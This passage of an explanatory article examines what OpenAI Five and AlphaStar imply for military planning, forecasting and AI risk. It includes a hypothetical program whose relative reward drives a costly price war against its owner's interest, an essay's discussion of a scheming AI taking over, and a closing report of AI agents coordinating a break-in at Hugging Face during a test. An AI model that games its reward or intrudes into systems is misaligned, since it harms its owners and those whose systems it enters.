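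This kind of training can still work when the rules change, as long as the developers get the new rules in time. OpenAI could download each new version of Dota 2 and train its system on it, but an army usually finds out about an enemy's new weapon when the enemy uses it.

Bargaining matters because most real competitors can both gain or both lose. Suppose that two countries are fighting over land worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war will cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth, on average,

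0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

to each country. If they divided the land equally, each would get 50. Any division that gives both sides more than 30 is better for both than war, although each may doubt that the other will keep to it. In StarCraft II, no agreement can leave both players better off, so AlphaStar had no reason to learn how to reach one.

Training for a zero-sum contest could even teach a program to harm a rival at its own expense. OpenAI Five's reward was relative to the enemy team's, which made sense in Dota 2. Suppose a program runs one of two airlines that each earn $10 million a year, and a price war would cut its own airline's profit to $4 million and the rival's to $1 million. If the program were rewarded for the difference, it would score 0 for peace and 3 for the price war, so it would start the price war and lose its owner $6 million a year.

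OpenAI could use a different reward for such a problem, but then the problem would fall outside its hypothesis. It would also be harder to train for, because the best strategy would depend on whether the rival cooperates.

### An example: supplying an army

Planning a major deployment means anticipating a force's needs over several months, establishing supply chains and arranging transport, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A much smaller, made-up case can show where the conditions fail.

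A commander has 100 trucks to supply a force for 30 days, and each truck carries 5 tonnes. On the long road, which is safe, a truck can make one delivery a day. On the short road it can make two, but ambushes destroy a fraction q of the remaining trucks at the end of each day. The total deliveries are

long road: 100 × 5 × 30 = 15,000 tonnes

short road: 100 × 10 × (1 − (1 − q)³⁰) / q tonnes

| Trucks lost each day (q) | Delivered by the short road | Trucks left after 30 days |
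|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26,000 tonnes | 74 |
| 5% | 15,700 tonnes | 21 |
| 10% | 9,600 tonnes | 4 |

If the simulator sets q at 1 per cent, a program will learn to use the short road. If the true figure is 10 per cent, the force will receive about a third less than it would have by the long road and will lose almost all the trucks. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the simulator has the wrong value for q.

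Self-play could solve part of this problem. A second program could control the ambushers and learn to attack wherever the convoys were predictable, and the first would then learn to vary its route. This is an advantage over a planning program that treats q as a fixed number. But the simulated ambushers could use only the weapons the designers had given them. If the real enemy had drones that could reach the long road, and the designers had left them out, the program would never have practised against them.

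The commander also has to decide what counts as success. At a loss rate of 5 per cent, the short road delivers 700 tonnes more than the long one but loses nearly 80 trucks and many of their crews. A reward for tonnes delivered would favour the short road. Including lives in the reward would probably change that, but somebody would have to decide how many tonnes a life is worth. This question doesn't arise in StarCraft II, because a sacrifice is worthwhile if it helps to win the game.

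People would also think of options that the simulator left out, such as repairing a railway or buying food locally. They might need a neighbouring country's permission to use its port, and that country would have its own interests.

Computers can still help with supply planning. During Operation Desert Storm, its 1991 campaign against Iraq, the US military used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. According to *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), the program let the military move tanks and heavy artillery to Saudi Arabia three weeks faster than would otherwise have been possible. This was long before any program could play StarCraft well, and moving known cargo to a known place is a much better defined problem than deciding what the army should do when it arrives.

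### RAND's comparison of games and military planning

The US Air Force's research laboratory asked RAND, an American research organisation, where AI could help with command and control, which means planning and directing military forces. In response, Walsh and colleagues at RAND scored ten games and test environments, including StarCraft II but not Dota 2, on ten features that make a problem difficult. They then scored ten military processes, such as planning air attacks, rescuing missing personnel and choosing new targets for nuclear weapons, on the same features.

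Each score runs from 0, for absent, to 4. On average, the games had 3 of the ten features and the military processes had 9.3. But the games included noughts and crosses and Tetris, which lowered the average. StarCraft II had five of the features, and a comparison with it alone is more informative. The last column averages the scores of the ten military processes:

| Source of difficulty | StarCraft II | Military processes |
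|---|---|---|
| Speed of operations | 4 | 2.2 |
| Many connected subproblems | 3 | 2.1 |
| Number of possible situations and actions | 2 | 1.8 |
| Missing information | 2 | 2.6 |
| Misleading or noisy signals | 1 | 2.2 |
| Actions with uncertain results | 0 | 0.6 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 1.1 |
| Changing conditions | 0 | 2.3 |
| Serious consequences | 0 | 2.8 |
| Shortage of data | 0 | 2.9 |

These scores partly support DeepMind's position. StarCraft II is about as complex as the military processes and hides almost as much information. The two differ most in how much data is available, how serious the consequences of failure are and how much conditions change, all of which affect whether a program can learn by practising. Walsh and colleagues found no simulators for rescuing missing personnel and only dozens of past cases, whereas DeepMind had 971,000 recorded games before AlphaStar began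 to practise.

Unclear goals were a smaller problem than one might expect. Three of the military processes, including planning the routes of cruise missiles, scored 0 for unclear goals. Staff officers often work from goals that somebody else has set, such as a ranked list of targets for air attacks. A program might therefore be able to do part of a headquarters' work even if nobody could write down a reward for winning the war.

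The scores are subjective. The researchers scored the games from documents and their own experience, but relied on interviews with serving officers for the military processes, and officers may rate their own work as harder than outsiders would. The study also compares the problems, not performance on them, so it can't show how well AlphaStar would have done at any of these tasks.

Walsh and colleagues also scored ten AI systems. The four that learned from experience averaged 0.8 out of 4 for robustness, the ability to cope with unexpected circumstances, while the six that did not learn averaged 2. All four learning systems, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, scored 0 for whether an expert could confirm that they worked as intended.

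The researchers combined these scores into a measure of how well a system suits a problem. For chess, AlphaZero got 33 and an older search method got 85, even though AlphaZero is the stronger player. The measure gives a lot of weight to whether people can understand and check a system, which matters in a headquarters but has little to do with strategic skill. Walsh and colleagues, who were writing about the systems of 2020, conclude that those built for games may be of limited use to the military "in their current form", partly because officers could not safely rely on them.

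One of their case studies did test learning directly. It compared two programs for recognising targets from the air, one trained by reinforcement learning alone and the other combining it with advice from a rule-based expert system. Only the combined program still worked well when the sensor data were noisy.

### A battle plan in StarCraft II

The US Army Research Laboratory has used StarCraft II as a simulator for military planning. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used versions of GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to do the planning. ("COA" stands for "course of action", the army's term for a possible plan.) On their special map, a force of 16 units has to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and capture an objective. They adapted the game's units to represent real ones, so a siege tank became an Abrams tank.

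The model received a description of the mission, some extracts from military doctrine, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. It gave each of its own units one order, such as attacking a particular enemy or advancing to a point on the map, and the units followed these orders until the battle ended. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit lost or forced back across a bridge.

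Without human help, the text-only version of the language model scored higher on average than earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning for the same battle. The best of those programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, whereas the language model produced a plan in seconds. After people commented on the plans, the best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert, who controlled the units throughout the battle with a mouse and keyboard.

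This is an impressive result for a model that had never practised the battle, but the test left out much of what makes war difficult. The enemy followed a script, and most of its units waited in fixed positions by the crossings. The model also knew where every enemy was, so it didn't have to deal with hidden information. AlphaStar's ladder games were much harder in both respects.

The people also supplied some of the strategy. In their first comment, they told the model to send both its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft. In the second, they told it to guard one bridge with only a scout and split most of the other units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. These are important tactical decisions, so the final score doesn't measure the model's planning alone.

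The sample was also effectively small. Goecks and Waytowich ran 50 simulations of each version, but these covered only five plans, and the game plays out nearly the same way each time, so a gap of 3.4 per cent could easily be chance.

The model's plans lost more friendly units than the earlier programs or the human did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because the model could not change its orders during the battle. Its high score also depended on the points system. A plan that destroys five more enemy units and loses four more friendly ones scores 10 points more, but many commanders would reject it.

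The experiment used models from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of what 2026 models could do. A better model would not fix its main weakness, which is that a high score shows only that a plan works in a modified version of StarCraft II. Goecks and Waytowich want future simulations to include an enemy commander with its own intentions and strategies.

### Prediction and judgement

Someone had to decide that the penalty for losing a unit should equal the reward for destroying an enemy. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI makes this kind of decision more important. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises their four parts of decision-making as data about a situation, prediction, judgement about how to act in line with one's goals and values, and action. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgement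 more valuable, just as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink.

The programs could generate as much data as their developers could afford, and the rules of Dota 2 and StarCraft II supplied the judgement by defining who had won. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that in war, the data and judgement may be missing or of lower quality. Success at StarCraft II is therefore good evidence that a program can learn which actions lead to a given goal, but no evidence that it can choose the goal.

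In the article's abstract, they also predict that armies that adopt AI will become more complex, because these armies will need people and procedures to manage data and judgement. They expect enemies to try to attack the data and judgement the AI depends on. In the supply example, the ambushers could leave the short road alone for a week so that the program learned it was safe, and then attack in force.

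The conclusion that relying more on AI will make people more important in war rests on an economic argument rather than an experiment. It depends on how much judgement people can supply in advance. A commander could state once how many trucks a delivery is worth and let a program make thousands of decisions on that basis. This works as long as the commander has foreseen the choices that will come up. That may often be true in a supply operation, but in a crisis between governments the goals can change from day to day.

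### Where the methods could work

Some real contests come close to OpenAI's conditions. A fight between two aircraft has two sides, a clear result and well-understood physics. Walsh and colleagues list a US military research programme called Air Combat Evolution among efforts to apply AI at this level. Simulators also exist for parts of larger tasks, such as planning air attacks and moving sensors, though in 2021 exploring every possibility in them could require too much computing. Cheaper computing would reduce that problem, but would not make a simulator's model of the enemy more accurate.

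Computers already help with strategy against real opponents in a few narrow cases. The US Coast Guard has used game theory to schedule its patrols in the port of Boston. As a simplified example, suppose that one boat guards two sites, a terminal worth 2 to an attacker and a dock worth 1. If the boat spends a fraction p of its time at the terminal, the attacker can expect to gain

2 × (1 − p) at the terminal, or 1 × p at the dock.

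The attacker's average gains at the two sites are equal when p is 2/3, so the boat should spend two-thirds of its time at the terminal, at unpredictable hours. The attacker then averages 2/3 at either site. If the boat always guarded the terminal, the attacker could gain 1 at the dock.

The port's real schedules also use a model of how attackers choose their targets. This scheduling is strategic planning against a thinking opponent, and it works because people have reduced the problem to a few sites with known values. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar handled far more possibilities, and OpenAI Five learned from rewards that came many minutes after its actions. If someone built an accurate simulator for a larger problem of the same kind, these systems' methods would be a sensible choice.

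### How to test whether game scores predict practical skill

None of this military research measured whether systems that do better at strategy games also do better at practical planning. A good test would record how a large group of general-purpose models perform in several strategy games, with the same software and time limits for all. The models would then do practical tasks they had not trained on, such as planning supplies for a real exercise or playing war games against experienced officers. Judges would assess the plans without knowing which model had produced each one.

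A simple correlation between the two sets of results would not be enough, because a more capable model might do better at everything. The researchers would also need a measure of general ability that involved no strategy. If r_GP is the correlation between game scores and practical results, and r_GA and r_PA are the correlations of each with general ability, the correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

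(r_GP − r_GA × r_PA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_PA²))

Suppose that game scores and practical results have a correlation of 0.7, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between game scores and practical results is only (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17. Game scores would then be a fair guide to which model to choose, but would add little information about strategy beyond what another test of ability had already provided. Researchers would also need about 140 models to distinguish a correlation that small from zero.

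An experiment would need fewer models and give a clearer answer. Researchers could take copies of one model, train half on strategy games and the other half for equally long on something else, and then compare the two groups' plans for a practical task. Park and colleagues' training experiment with an online shop was similar, but a test of strategic skill would need a practical task with an opponent trying to make the plan fail.

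## What did people in the AI risk debate conclude from these results?

People who worry about advanced AI drew different conclusions from OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Some treated the wins as a warning, or as evidence that more computing power would produce far more capable systems. Others thought that skill at a game was little evidence of general intelligence or of power in the real world. Later progress has best supported the argument about computing power, although that progress came from language models rather than larger game-playing systems.

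### Musk's warning

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, celebrated on Twitter the night its one-on-one bot beat Dendi at Dota 2 in August 2017. He called the game "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go". GeekWire (2017) reported that he also joined a discussion about the dangers of AI that night and wrote that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". North Korea had just threatened to fire missiles at Guam (Segarra, *Elon Musk*, 2017). In another post, he compared AI with cars, planes, food and drugs, which governments regulate because they can endanger the public (The Hill, *Elon Musk*, 2017).

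Musk did not explain how a Dota 2 match was relevant to the danger. Perhaps he meant that machines were overtaking people at harder and harder tasks, and that governments should act before the tasks became important. The bot was poor evidence for this, since it played only the one-on-one game and visitors to the same tournament found ways to beat it. But Musk had often warned about AI, and the case for regulation didn't depend on the match.

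### The argument from computing power

Musk also thanked Microsoft for the "massive processing power" behind the bot. In May 2018, the month before OpenAI Five's main training began, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, compared with sevenfold if it had doubled every two years. OpenAI concluded that if the trend continued, people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". *On AI and Compute*, a response on the LessWrong forum, describes a first reaction, probably shared by others, that the trend was "evidence that powerful AI is closer than we think".

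Carey (2018) replied that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. A rough calculation shows why. Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computation by about 11.5 a year. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost of the largest experiment still grows by

11.5 / 1.41 ≈ 8.2 times a year.

A run that cost $10 million would cost more than $5 billion three years later.

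The game projects did not keep up with the trend either. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from October 2017, had used about 1,800 petaflop/s-days of compute. At the same rate of growth, that figure would have reached about 70,000 by the match against OG eighteen months later, but OpenAI Five had used 770.

OpenAI Five was more important as evidence of what extra computing power could achieve. Its success with an existing algorithm is good evidence that researchers can underestimate old methods that nobody has yet tried on a large scale. It doesn't show that scaling up existing methods will solve every problem, since few problems have a perfect simulator.

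Efficiency mattered as well as computing power, even within the project. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* counts Rerun, which overtook OpenAI Five with a fifth of the computation, as an example of training becoming more efficient. Another example is AlphaZero, which reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the computation. Such savings strengthen the argument for fast progress, because capabilities can then arrive sooner than hardware growth alone would suggest. Rerun probably exaggerates the effect, because part of its saving came from not having to repeat ten months of changes to the network.

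### An AlphaStar the size of a human brain

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies how soon transformative AI might arrive, used AlphaStar in a thought experiment. He asked what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. One of his answers was "OmegaStar", a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger, or about the size of a human brain. He estimated that AlphaStar had a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, the connections between its brain cells.

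AlphaStar's training had taken about 10²³ operations, so OmegaStar would need about 10³⁰ to learn StarCraft II. Kokotajlo then proposed training it for as long on each of the 30,000 games sold on Steam, an online shop:

10³⁰ × 30,000 = 3 × 10³⁴ operations

This is about a third of his imaginary budget of 10³⁵, though he rounded it down to a tenth. With the rest, OmegaStar would learn to predict the next word of everything on the internet, and then talk to billions of people.

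The purpose was to influence a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who works on AI timelines. Her method first asks how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" system, one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, using only the knowledge of 2020. It then estimates when somebody could afford that much. In simplified form,

probability that it is possible by year t = F(c_t + a_t)

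F(x) is the probability that 10^x operations would be enough with 2020 methods. The largest affordable training run in year t uses 10^(c_t) operations, and better methods have by then cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 10^(a_t). If a laboratory could afford 10³⁰ operations and better methods had cut the requirement a thousandfold, c_t would be 30 and a_t would be 3, so the probability would be F(33).

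Cotra put F(35) at roughly 50 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at 90 per cent. He calculated that raising her figure to even 80 per cent would move the middle of her forecast from about 2050 to about 2040.

*Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* objected that the argument matters only if people could soon obtain a trillion times more computing power. (An "OOM" is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) Kokotajlo answered that he did not believe they could. In Cotra's method, better algorithms and larger budgets gradually close the gap between available and required computing power, so the thought experiment concerns only the size of that gap.

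His answer deals with that objection, but the step from many games to general ability is weaker. Kokotajlo wrote only that OmegaStar might begin to transfer skills from one game to another. When Park and colleagues trained small language models on ten games, the models improved very little at a game they had not practised, though they were far smaller than OmegaStar. To reject the argument, a sceptic would also have to doubt the four other projects Kokotajlo described, including a giant language model that divides tasks among copies of itself.

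### AlphaStar's blocked factories

Some people interested in AI risk were less impressed. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a 2019 LessWrong post, praises DeepMind for making reinforcement learning (RL) work in such a large game. But it argues that AlphaStar was not progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, because it lacked causal reasoning. A person can predict how an opponent will respond to a strategy and choose a different one, but AlphaStar learned to avoid a bad strategy only after other agents in its league had discovered how to exploit it.

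The post's best example is a game in which AlphaStar trapped its new units with its own factories. Terran factories can fly, so it could have freed the units by lifting one. Instead it destroyed a factory and immediately began rebuilding it in the same place. The post also explains a weakness of the league, whose Zerg agents had settled on early attacks. As a result, the Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a Zerg player who built up strength for a long game.

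One commenter below the post asked what "genuine causal reasoning" meant. The neural network in DeepMind's Go program plays at a professional level even without searching ahead, and it handles positions that did not appear in its training. The commenter argued that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually find, and that AlphaStar's network may have been too small. Another commenter checked the factory game and found that it was played by a version from the middle of AlphaStar's training, not the final one. The two versions had fairly similar ratings, so this weakens the example only a little.

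The post had claimed that DeepMind was giving up on beating the best players, but a newer AlphaStar soon beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four of five games at an exhibition. The author withdrew that claim but kept the rest of the argument because of how AlphaStar lost the fifth game. Playing as Terran, it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack long after Serral had moved on to a stronger army.

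Serral was playing without a warm-up or his own equipment. According to another commenter, a streamer playing under the same conditions at the same event won seven of ten games and had largely figured out AlphaStar by the end. These are forum reports of a few informal games, but they fit the evidence that practised opponents could find weaknesses in such systems.

The criticism of AlphaStar's play was well founded, but the conclusion about AGI depended on an undefined term. In 2020 the author made the same complaint about GPT-3, an early large language model. Its successors are harder to dismiss this way. By any practical standard, one model that Huang and Xiao tested reasoned about causes when it found by experiment why its StarCraft program was slow to finish a game and fixed the fault.

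### Does better strategy bring power?

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI is unlikely to out-plan governments and companies, even if it can out-plan the best game players. Their essay discusses chess and Go, not Dota 2 or StarCraft II, but its argument applies to all four.

They distinguish short-term goals, whose results people can check, from long-term ones, such as a company's strategy for the next decade. Designing a bridge and winning a game of chess are both short-term in this sense. They expect AI to become extremely good at short-term work, but they believe that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns over longer periods because the world is too unpredictable. Similarly, the best weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin for tomorrow but hardly at all for a date months away. A scheming AI would also face people who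 had powerful short-term AI of their own.

Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for the heads of large companies and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if raw intelligence were the key to leadership, the leaders should have scored highest.

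This evidence is weak because people become leaders partly through ambition and connections, and differences among humans are a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. One reader also commented that an AI would need a large advantage from long-range strategy in only one area. The point about unpredictability is stronger, and it is consistent with the fact that game-playing programs are limited in war and business by the lack of an accurate simulator.

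The essay's technical argument fits Dota 2 less well. Barak and Edelman write that if each action has some chance p of leading to a dead end, the chance of still receiving a useful reward after H actions is

(1 − p)^H

and so shrinks exponentially. With a p of just 0.1 per cent and Dota 2's 20,000 decisions, this would be about two in a billion, yet OpenAI Five learned to play, and so did the small version rewarded only for the result. In self-play both sides start out equally bad and one of them always wins, so few mistakes are dead ends. Long-term plans in the real world rarely come with an opponent of exactly the right strength, so the problem that Barak and Edelman describe may still apply there.

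### Did AI researchers see StarCraft coming?

Forecasts from before AlphaStar can help test how well experts understood progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted in May and June 2016, 352 responded. Of these, 24 considered when an AI would be able to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time.

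Each person's answers gave a curve F_i(t), the probability that the milestone would be feasible within t years. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_24(t)) / 24

This average reached 50 per cent after six years, in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers and got a date of mid-2022 or early 2023, depending on the method. An average can hide disagreement. If half the group thought a date 80 per cent likely and the other half thought it 20 per cent likely, the average would be 50 per cent, although nobody believed that figure.

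Other forecasts concerned the easier task of beating any professional. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar did it that December. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 258 people answered the question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, and their median date was 8 August 2019. Metaculus resolved the question as of 24 January 2019, when DeepMind announced its wins over TLO and MaNa. In the combined forecast, there was a 75 per cent chance of a date later than 29 January, so the result was a surprise, but not an enormous one.

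The experts' question was much stricter, requiring the AI to play "given a video of the screen". One participant quotes the full wording in the forum discussion *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Requirement | AlphaStar's record |
|---|---|
| Play the best human players | it met Serral in an informal exhibition, and a wider range of players on the ladder |
| Win at least half the games | it won four of five against Serral, but its ladder ratings were below TLO's |
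| Play from a video of the screen | it did not, because the game's interface gave it a list of units |

AlphaStar clearly fails the last requirement. The games against Serral don't show whether it meets the others, because even under fair conditions an evenly matched player would win at least four out of five games about 19 per cent of the time.

Whether the milestone was feasible is still arguable, because the survey counted a milestone as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year, whether or not it tried. One participant in the discussion thought either verdict was reasonable. The argument for feasibility is that DeepMind could have removed AlphaStar's speed limits and trained a second network to read the screen. That is plausible but not certain. In DeepMind's short test, agents without a speed limit were weaker than those with one.

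Levermore (2023) scored all 32 of the survey's milestones. He first counted StarCraft as achieved, then changed his mind after a reader pointed out that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players. He used the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. The experts got 0.21, so they did only slightly better. The dispute over StarCraft made no difference to this result. Levermore treated the forecast as 50 per cent, which adds 0.25 to the sum whichever way one decides.

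In the answers he used, the experts gave a 90 per cent chance of success within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, and neither AlphaStar nor the language models that have since played StarCraft II have publicly met every requirement. This probably reflects the laboratories' priorities more than their abilities, since DeepMind stopped and nobody else has had much reason to finish the work.

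### What happened next

The games seem to have had little effect on researchers' expectations for AI as a whole. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers. One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
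| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The researchers' predicted date moved by one year over the period that included OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers did not necessarily ignore the games, since the small change could also mean that progress was about as fast as they expected. But language models clearly surprised them far more. Levermore likewise found that AI had advanced faster than the experts predicted in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

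Today's leading systems began as networks trained to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, not as larger versions of AlphaStar. This training requires neither an opponent nor a score. It also reversed the order imagined for OmegaStar, which was to learn games first and read the internet afterwards. Barak and Edelman, writing when GPT-3 was still a leading example, noted that the most exciting advances outside games had come without reinforcement learning. The people who had expected scale to matter were therefore right about computing power, but the game results had not shown them which kind of system to enlarge.

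Developers later returned to reinforcement learning on a large scale. They now take a model that has learned from text and train it further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This is closer to AlphaStar's method than to OpenAI Five's, because the model first imitates people and then improves by trial and error. Those who dismissed AlphaStar as a dead end were therefore wrong about the method, even if they were right that a system trained to play StarCraft would not become a general intelligence.

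Concern about AI now rests mainly on agents that act in real computer systems, not on programs that play games. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) describes how the agents worked together.
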